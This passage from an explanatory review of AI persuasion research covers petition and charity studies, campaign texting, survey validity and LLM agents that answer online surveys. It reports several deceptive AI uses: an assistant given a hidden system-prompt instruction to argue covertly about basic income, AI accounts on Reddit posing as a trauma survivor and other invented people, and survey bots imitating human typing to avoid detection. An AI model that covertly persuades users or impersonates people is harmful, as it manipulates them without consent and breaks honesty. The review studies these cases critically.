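| Combination | Use any of the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Planning | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Lead the person from shared values to a promise to act | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
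| Regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were modest. With 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily explain the 2.5-point gap between the combination and planning, but it is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point gap between the combination and facts about the issue. The choice of strategy mattered far more for opinions, where support for the petition rose by 0.02 to 0.25 SD, depending on the strategy.

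Signing rose more in the second study than in the first, and newer strategies do not fully explain the difference. Presenting facts about the issue, a strategy both studies tested, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The second study also used some newer models and different petitions, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

An older analysis of charity conversations also suggests that practical details help. According to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2019) compared ten strategies in 252 dialogues and found that only one, providing information about the donation itself, was significantly associated with giving. However, the strategies were not randomly assigned, and the analysis did not correct for the higher chance of a false positive when running ten tests.

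### Were opinion and action really unrelated?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first study, five models each received three types of instruction, which made 15 versions of the persuasive conversation. The researchers calculated each version's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. If the versions that raised support most also raised signing most, the correlation between the two effects would be close to 1. It was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

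These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on few versions. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Random error in the estimates also pulls a correlation toward zero. Each version in the first study had only about 430 participants, so its signing rate could be off by 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction.

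The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so the participants whose opinions changed most may still have been the most likely to sign. The result gives reason to doubt that a ranking of models or strategies by their effect on opinion would also hold for action, but it does not show that a person's opinions have no influence on what they do.

There is stronger evidence that information affects opinions and signing differently. The versions that participants said they learned more from also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. With only 15 versions, the interval around −0.15 is wide, from about −0.61 to 0.39, but all of it is well below 0.87.

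The randomised comparisons show the same pattern. In the first study, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But the two raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second study, facts produced about 4 points less signing than the average of the other strategies. Facts still led many people to sign, but high claim density, which helps a chatbot change opinions, did not increase signing relative to the other approaches.

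One explanation is that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Opinions changed most among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose most among those who did. Campaigners call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. Supporters already agree, but may need a prompt or a plan to act. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions changed less only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so a new study would need to confirm it.

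### Raising money for charity

In the last of their contests between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could raise more money than professionals. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The firm's canvassers had already lost to the AI at changing opinions, but they knew this cause well.

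Participants typically spent ten minutes chatting by text with either one of 18 canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, and were not told which. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity, so each percentage point of the bonus equals a penny.

The AI raised average giving by 21.3 points (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's lead of 14.7 points is well established. It is less certain that the AI was about three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be close to zero or above 11 points. The AI increased the share of people who gave something by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

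Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven strategies from the petition study, with the largest gap for planning, even though Claude was told to use only one of them. The researchers note that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their partner more highly. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how Claude succeeded. Claude also wrote at its usual speed and length. Limiting both had removed the AI's lead in the contest over opinions, but the researchers did not test whether it would do the same here.

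The effect on giving in the charity study was much larger than the 4.9 points in the first petition study. In the petition study, the AI asked people to sign a petition, and the request for money came afterwards from the survey. In the charity study, the donation was the whole purpose of the conversation. The two studies also used different charities and models, so the size of the effect in one study is a poor guide to the effect of another request.

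In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead was now 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so most of its original advantage had gone. The study could have missed a small lasting effect, since the control group started with only 341 people. The follow-up was also not preregistered.

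The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for a single action than for an opinion. The charity keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind, and a signature still counts after the signer has forgotten it. The lack of a lasting effect is more of a problem for regular giving, which depends on donors repeatedly deciding not to cancel.

### What a signature or a few pence is worth

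These acts are real, but people give up very little by doing them. The average AppcoUK donor gave about £36.50, while the AI added 21 pence to the average gift. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had just received, which people may part with more easily than their savings. In the first petition study, the bonus ranged from £0.50 to £4. When it was £2 or £4, the AI's effect was about 12 pence. That is roughly 4 percent of the money available, close to the 4.9 percent across all bonus sizes. This suggests the effect does not disappear as soon as the sum increases, but nobody knows whether it would persist for a donation of £40 a month.

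Signing a petition may lead to little further action. *Mapping the e-petition ecosystem through Social Media*, which tracked calls to sign petitions on X in seven European languages, reports that this activism was tied to particular issues and that few people kept it up. Karpf, who wrote *Analytic Activism*, argues that the effect of a digital petition cannot be judged apart from the campaign around it. By that reasoning, the email addresses may have been more useful to the organisations than the signatures, because the organisations could use them to ask signers for something else.

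Participants could sign a petition or donate on the same screen minutes after the conversation, whereas a voter has to remember an intention, sometimes for weeks, and then act on it without the chatbot. Planning when, where and how to act might help more with voting than with signing a petition, but these experiments did not test that.

The participants were also paid about £12 an hour to listen, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £2 in pay and raised an additional 21 pence for the charity. A fundraiser could profit from such conversations only if people took part unpaid or gave far more. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

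## How much do chatbots persuade in ordinary use?

Chatbots seem to change opinions far less in ordinary use than in survey experiments. In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant slipped arguments about universal basic income into everyday conversations for eight weeks and moved opinion by 0.034 SD. One conversation openly about the subject moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. However, the experiment covered only one issue and one cautious form of covert persuasion, and political campaigns have begun to use chatbots that argue openly.

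### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up for a new AI assistant. It had most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude, including web search and voice conversations, and people could import their preferences from another chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during that time.

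The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. They added a confidential instruction to the system prompt for the 1,422 people in the stealth group, telling the model to argue against the user's view of basic income. The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary assistant, as did the other 632, who also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The hidden instruction let the assistant raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The assistant could make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and had to skip the subject if there was no natural opening. A second model checked each attempt, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that this model judged forced.

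Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few people have firm views, and it relates to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also have a reason to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

### Four in ten users never met the topic

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. So, for all three groups, they put an economics story at the top of the assistant's daily news digest and, a week later, added suggested economic topics to its home page.

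By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had had at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. At the pace before the changes, that would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. It could also work in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, so users it was supposed to win over to the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations, compared with 1.8 for the others.

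Because all the groups received the same changes, the comparison between them remained fair. But participants also earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, so an operator using the same instruction in ordinary use would probably not get even 60 percent.

### Dividing the effect by exposure

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the stealth assistant, including those who never saw its arguments, with everyone else. It estimates the average effect on users if a company gave its chatbot such an instruction.

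The effect was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. It was statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, which looked only for movement toward the side the assistant argued. On the hypothetical ballot, the stealth assistant moved about one vote in every 100 (interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 for the overt conversation.

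To learn what the arguments did to people who met them, researchers cannot simply compare exposed users with unexposed ones. People who often talk to a chatbot about money and jobs may differ in other ways from people who never do. Velez and colleagues instead estimated the complier effect, which is the average effect on people who met the arguments because they were in the stealth group. They divided the intention-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that the assignment caused:

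complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Here 0.51 means the assignment raised the share of users who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60 percent because some conversations mentioned basic income without arguing for that side.

The division depends on two assumptions. The first, which is easy to accept, is that assignment to the stealth group never made anyone less likely to encounter the arguments. The second is that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through the conversations counted. If the vaguer mentions also changed opinions, 0.07 is too high.

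The complier effect, which is the estimated effect on people who met the arguments, was about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation. The arguments were therefore less persuasive as well as rare.

### Why the arguments did so little

The stealth arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, while the chatbot in the overt conversation wrote about 212 words on it. Other experiments found that chatbots persuade best when they supply many facts, which is hard to do in one or two sentences.

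Time also worked against them. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation within minutes, but many users in the stealth group had met the arguments weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening for basic income within 24 hours of that survey, and among them the complier effect was 0.14 SD. The tenfold gap can therefore be split roughly into three parts:

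- people who never met the arguments: 1 / 0.51 ≈ 2.0
- fading before the final survey: 0.14 / 0.068 ≈ 2.1
- shorter arguments, made in passing: 0.36 / 0.14 ≈ 2.6

Their product is about 11, close to the ratio of 0.36 to 0.034. The split is only a rough guide, because the people with a recent opening were not a random group and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. Using conversations from before the treatment, the researchers predicted which users would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. The estimate is imprecise, however, and its interval includes an effect about twice the average for people whose predicted exposure was one standard deviation above average.

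A hidden instruction can work better when people discuss the subject at length, as the researchers paid them to do in the side experiment on social media. The effect in that experiment was 0.168 SD at first and shrank to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

### What users noticed

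Stealth persuasion slightly hurt the assistant's reputation. On a five-point scale, the stealth group rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for being biased. They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) and to keep using it (by 0.14 points). Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this could lose users to competitors.

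These results are weaker evidence than the effect on opinion. They were barely statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked, and the researchers had registered them as exploratory. Users in the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payment gave both groups a reason to keep participating. The overt chatbot was far more conspicuous. It scored 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade than a chatbot discussing autumn, while the equivalent difference for the stealth assistant was 0.13 SD.

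### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that chatbots pose to democracies. Their conclusion is right if someone reads a survey result as a forecast for the average user, because most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. The table also shows how many conversations per million the percentages from that analysis would represent.

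| Subject of US conversations with Claude | Share | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 57,500 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 5,100 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 100 |

Political talk is also rare in other data. Only 0.7 percent of conversations in the field experiment concerned the midterm elections, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.04 percent abortion. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent of American conversations in data from April and May, and only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

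Shares this small can still amount to many conversations. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Political use also rose on Election Day, when about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was therefore roughly ten times as high as in September.

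Most of those people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. In less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That may not be true of someone who asks about an unfamiliar judge on the morning of the vote, because they have few existing opinions about the judge and will vote before any effect has had much time to fade.

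The experiment also doesn't show how much a more determined company could persuade people. Velez and colleagues used only a system prompt, without the post-training that can make models more persuasive, and their participants had used the assistant for just four weeks beforehand. A company could have its chatbot argue more forcefully or on many issues at once. But outsiders could send the chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, and they would detect a bolder campaign more easily.

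It is harder to say how testing only one issue affected the results. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects, where people have firmer views. If they are right, their choice of issue made stealth persuasion look stronger than it usually would be, but testing one issue cannot show how much the effect varies.

Even a tiny effect could decide a close election. Suppose 30 percent of voters use the same assistant and it moves one in 100 of their votes:

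votes moved = 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3 percent of all votes

change in the margin = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percentage points

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. This example uses the best estimate from the imaginary ballot, but that result is also compatible with no effect. The example may also overstate the effect, because the assistant in the experiment always argued against the user's view. A company that favoured one side would spend much of its effort trying to persuade people who already agreed.

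The tenfold gap also reflects more than the difference between surveys and ordinary life, because the two treatments differed in how openly the chatbot argued, how much it wrote and how soon the researchers measured the result. Some campaigns now use chatbots that argue openly with people who aren't paid to listen, but the experiment did not test one.

### Campaigns that text voters

During the 2026 midterms, a growing number of American campaigns used LLMs to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns loaded the model with approved material and told it how to engage people. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a Republican strategist explained that a person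 almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

Such a system can hold thousands of conversations in a day, but few voters reply. The table shows the available figures, which come from vendors and campaigns. The Wisconsin figures are from KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, those for Vector Political from NPR, and the last row from Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

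| Sender | Texts sent or voters contacted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Convos, for a group active in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race | More than 1 million voters | More than 10,000 conversations |
| Vector Political, total for the year to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations |
| One midterm campaign | Not given | 1.7 percent of voters replied |

The first two rows work out to about one conversation for every 100 voters or texts. Vector Political reported that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. These figures are compatible with that rate if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

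Even if the conversations worked as well as they do in experiments, these numbers would limit their influence. Suppose each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin was as effective as the overt conversation about basic income:

10,000 × 0.21 = 2,100 votes, or about 0.2 percent of the voters contacted

This is probably too optimistic. Voters seldom hear arguments about basic income but hear many about candidates, and people who answer a campaign's text may already support its candidate. The candidate Convos promoted won by a large margin, so 2,100 votes would not have changed the result.

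Simon expects this kind of bottleneck to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli agrees and cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas one might expect Republicans to have beaten the polls if the advertisements had worked. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads, and many posted AI-written replies to their own posts.

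This evidence shows that AI has not transformed elections, but it cannot rule out smaller effects. A four-point polling error would hide a 0.2-point shift from text conversations, and many other things also affect how a party performs. Advertisements and social media posts are one-way messages, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots, which hold conversations.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

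*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to persuade people with a chatbot. They ran two survey experiments comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with videos of a person making the same case. In the first, with 5,150 participants, a conversation with the chatbot about immigration was about as persuasive as a three-minute video by a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, which covered three issues, the videos were about as persuasive as the chatbot or slightly more so.

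The researchers then simulated the whole process, including the price of reaching people. Persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods. The reasoning resembles the division by exposure:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take part / share of participants persuaded

If it cost $5 to get someone into a conversation and one in ten changed their mind, each persuaded voter would cost $50. The cost of generating the text hardly matters. A more persuasive model or a cheaper way of attracting people would lower the cost per persuaded voter.

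At the estimated prices, persuading 10,000 voters with chatbots would cost between $480,000 and $750,000, compared with $1 million by traditional methods. Hedrih reports that traditional methods still scale better, so a large campaign might run out of voters willing to chat while it still had money to spend.

### Why field evidence is scarce

Companies such as OpenAI and Google control the chatbots people use, so outside researchers cannot randomly vary the system prompts. Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant and recruit users, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters they emailed enrolled. Paying all 3,160 people $4 a week for eight weeks would have cost about $100,000, not counting the surveys and computing.

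Small effects also require many participants. In the field experiment, the standard error was 0.018 SD. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD with an ordinary two-sided test requires a standard error of about 0.034 / 2.8 ≈ 0.012. The study would therefore have needed:

2,566 × (0.018 / 0.012)² ≈ 5,800 people answering the final survey

Campaigns and their vendors already have larger audiences and could randomise who receives an AI text, but they have little reason to publish the results. Vendors told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they do not know how voters would react.

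Ethical concerns are another obstacle, because the most realistic test of covert persuasion is one that participants do not know about. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers revealed that they had run such a test.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posted more than a thousand replies, and that in some the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

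Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. According to a draft of the study quoted in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, the AI's replies were three to six times more persuasive than human ones by this measure, though the comparison was not controlled.

Ho (2025) reported that the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it, and that the moderators then informed the forum's 3.8 million members. The moderators filed an ethics complaint asking the university to stop publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Their main objection was that nobody had given informed consent. The experiment also broke the forum's rules against undisclosed AI and automated accounts. Matt Hodgkinson, a member of the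 Committee on Publication Ethics who was speaking for himself, called the deception excessive in a report carried by iAfrica and said the researchers had even lied to the AI about consent.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was so important that it was "crucial to conduct a study of this kind", in a message quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. BGR reported that they also said the study was low-risk and could help online communities defend themselves.

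The first argument has some merit. People who want to manipulate a forum will not ask permission, so a test that forewarns everyone may underestimate the danger. Linch similarly considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason. However, the question's importance alone cannot justify deceiving people if a less harmful study could answer much of it. The risk was also not obviously low, since someone who described a real assault might have received sympathy and advice from an invented survivor.

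Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning and planned to tighten its reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Because the results remain unpublished, other researchers cannot properly check them, so deceiving the users produced little of scientific use.

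### Two kinds of consent

Velez and colleagues also used hidden persuasion, but only on people who had agreed to be in a study.

| | Reddit experiment | Assistant experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to take part | None | Given before the first survey |
| What people knew at the time | Nothing about the study | They were in a study and might meet persuasive information |
| Apparent source of the arguments | Ordinary people, some with invented lives | An AI assistant |
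| Ethics review | Committee recommended changes but could not enforce them | Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt |

An exempt study is one that an American university considers low-risk enough to skip full committee review. The researchers also set up instant alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could step in.

Consent in the assistant experiment was still incomplete. Participants agreed to the possibility of persuasion, but they were not told about the topic or the hidden instruction. Telling them would have made the stealth persuasion overt. Whether general consent is enough depends on the stakes. A few sentences about basic income can do little harm, but general consent would be a weak defence for covert advice about someone's health or marriage.

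Asking for consent also affects the results. People who know they may meet persuasive information could be more guarded, as in the experiments with warnings, and people who sign up may differ from those who ignore the invitation. The effect on unsuspecting users may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.034 SD.

Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by working with old posts. The forum's moderators did not object when OpenAI tested its models on an offline archive of forum discussions, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But such studies can show only how convincing raters find an argument, not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

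## What can make the results misleading?

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike at the start, but a result can still mislead if participants only imagine their partner, quit partway through or have an AI answer for them. In studies of how people behave toward chatbots, these problems can exaggerate or hide differences between how participants treat people and machines. In persuasion studies, they more often make chatbots look more influential than they are in daily life.

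### Imagined partners

Some partner studies have participants read a scenario, such as a complaint to a hotel's chatbot, instead of interacting with a partner. This method tends to make machines look worse. The table shows two kinds of response for which Zhou and colleagues could compare imagined encounters with real-time ones. Negative figures mean machines scored lower than people.

| Response | Imagined encounter: g (95% interval) | Real-time encounter: g (95% interval) |
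|---|---|---|
| Relational qualities, such as rapport and empathy | −0.71 (−1.20 to −0.22), 5 studies | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.23), 12 studies |
| Responsibility for an outcome | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.41), 9 studies | −0.19 (−0.59 to 0.21), 3 studies |

Nine of the 12 responsibility studies used scenarios, so the pooled gap of −0.51 may be a poor guide to how people blame a machine they have worked with. But the three real-time studies are too few to show that the gap disappears when people work with a real machine. All nine scenario studies took place online and all three real-time studies in a laboratory, so the setting could also explain the difference in results.

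People who imagine a chatbot probably rely on their general beliefs about chatbots, and those beliefs can change quickly. Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with an LLM made people rate AI as much more supportive. Researchers can avoid this problem by having participants interact with a real partner, and can reserve imagined scenarios for events they cannot stage, such as a medical error.

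### Disguised partners

Real-time studies have a different weakness, because participants may not believe what researchers tell them about their partner. Suppose people give £4 to a partner they think is human and £3 to a machine. If 30 percent of those with a supposed human suspect a program and give only £3, the average gift in that group is:

0.7 × £4 + 0.3 × £3 = £3.70

The measured gap shrinks from £1 to 70 pence. People may increasingly suspect that their partner is an LLM. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn that this suspicion may change how much people cooperate, trust or disclose, even if no LLM is involved.

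A hidden person operating the supposed machine can also mask a difference by making the machine seem more capable than a real one. Zhou and colleagues found no significant gap in relational qualities with either hidden operators (g = 0.12, from only eight studies) or machines that ran on their own (g = 0.02, from only four).

Researchers often ask participants afterwards who they thought their partner was. Excluding those who doubted what they were told can create a new bias, because the people who remain may be more trusting than those in the other group. It is safer to analyse all participants in their assigned groups and report the doubts separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* avoided false descriptions by not telling participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers did not ask participants to guess either, since most had several conversations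 and the question could have affected the later ones.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose to participants "demand characteristics." Participants who notice them may give answers meant to please the researcher, and such answers usually exaggerate the effect. The purpose is hard to hide in a persuasion study when participants state an opinion, hear arguments against it and then state it again.

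Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may distort its results less than expected. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with over 12,000 participants, telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Some of them saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, including the side it would argue, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This made the chatbot less persuasive. If participants mainly wanted to be helpful to the researchers, knowing which side the chatbot would argue should have made them move further toward it. The test is imperfect, because the instructions also gave people a reason to resist, and some may have thought the researchers wanted to see resistance. Helpfulness also doesn't easily explain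 effects that last for months.

Researchers can describe a study truthfully but broadly when they recruit, and ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. They can also measure actions that require giving something up, such as donations. In studies that compare human and machine partners, it helps to give each participant only one kind, because someone who answers questions about both can easily see what the researchers are comparing.

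### People who leave

Suppose a chatbot argues for free bus travel with 100 people and changes nobody's mind, while 100 others chat about gardening. In each group, half the people rate the policy at 60 and half at 40, so both averages are 50. Then 20 of the sceptics arguing with the chatbot get annoyed and quit. The average among those who stay is:

(50 × 60 + 30 × 40) / 80 = 52.5

The chatbot appears to have raised support by 2.5 points. If bored supporters had quit instead, it would appear to have lowered support. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only make the biased estimate more precise.

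A method called Lee bounds shows how much damage uneven departures could have done. Researchers remove people from the fuller group until both groups have kept the same share. Here they would drop 20 people from the gardening group:

- Without its 20 strongest supporters, the group averages 47.5, so the effect is 5.0 points.
- Without its 20 strongest sceptics, it averages 52.5, so the effect is zero.

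The true effect, zero, falls within this range. The method assumes that the chatbot made some people more likely to leave and nobody less likely.

In the contests between AI and expert persuaders, 3.5 to 5.0 percent of participants left before giving their final answer. In the first two experiments, they left less often when talking to an AI than to a human. The AI was still more persuasive at both the lower and upper Lee bounds, which account for uneven drop-out. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a larger share of participants dropped out, but the rates were nearly equal across groups, with 81.2 to 81.3 percent of each group answering the final survey.

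Researchers can also bias their results by discarding short conversations. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which compared three chatbots discussing defence spending, lost 178 people to connection errors, unfinished surveys and conversations with fewer than the required six exchanges. If one chatbot was more tiresome than the others, the people who finished talking to it would be more patient than those who finished talking to the others.

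### The comparison group

The size of a persuasive effect depends on what the comparison group does. In the British experiments with 19 models, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points compared with no persuasion, but by only 2.9 points compared with reading a 200-word message. The second figure measures only what conversation added to a written argument.

Having the control group chat about a neutral topic keeps side effects of conversation, such as a better mood or fatigue, from being counted as persuasion. This works only if the topic doesn't affect the opinion being studied. A conversation about antibiotics would be a poor control in a study of vaccine mandates, because it could change how people feel about medicine.

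To judge a chatbot's effect on society, it is often most useful to compare it with whatever it replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so whether a chatbot that makes some errors leaves people worse informed depends on what they would otherwise have heard.

### Paid attention

Persuasion experiments usually pay people to read arguments that many would skip. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges with the chatbot, and the contests with expert persuaders excluded people who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. These rules are reasonable for measuring the effect of a conversation, but they exaggerate the effect on members of the public, who can leave the chat at any time, as the much smaller field results suggest.

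Volunteers also differ from other people. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, 84 percent of those who answered the final survey had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of registered voters in the three states. Democrats made up 51 percent of respondents but 39 percent of registered voters. These differences distort the average effect only if the over-represented groups respond differently from others. Researchers can weight the answers to match the population's age or party, but weighting can't show how people who refuse to talk with a chatbot would respond.

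In the partner studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, participants were 29 years old on average, and none of the studies came from Africa or South America. Most of the studies covered a single encounter, so they cannot show how people treat a machine they have used for months.

### Survey answers written by AI

Answers to online surveys can come from an LLM, although researchers have long assumed that a coherent answer comes from a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested this assumption by building a program that completes surveys. The program gives an LLM an invented identity, including an age, education and political party, and a memory of its previous answers. It can also imitate human typing, including typos. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It declined almost every task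 that would have exposed it as a machine, such as reciting the US Constitution. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey paid $1.50.

People who click at random usually make an effect look smaller, because they answer alike in every group. AI-written answers can make it look larger. Westwood ran the program through an experiment on whether people are readier to support a military strike if the target is not a democracy. It correctly guessed the hypothesis in more than 84 percent of trials. Its support differed by 34 points between the two versions, compared with about 10 points among people in an earlier study. If such programs supplied a tenth of the answers, researchers would measure:

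0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 34 = 12.4 points

The true effect among people would be 10, so the result would be about a quarter too large. In a second experiment, on welfare, the program's answers exaggerated the effect by only 3 points. Westwood tested questionnaires, not conversations, so it is unclear how much a chatbot would change such a program's answers.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood's paper overstates the danger. A program that can complete one survey may still fail to keep an account on a survey panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, devices and behaviour over time. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still important, because Westwood did not test whether the program could stay on a panel.

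Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how common it is for AI agents to answer online surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Seven tests didn't work, because the agents passed them or too many people failed them. The five that worked included hidden instructions that only software would read and checks for unnatural typing. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of these five.

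| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk sample | 41.0% |
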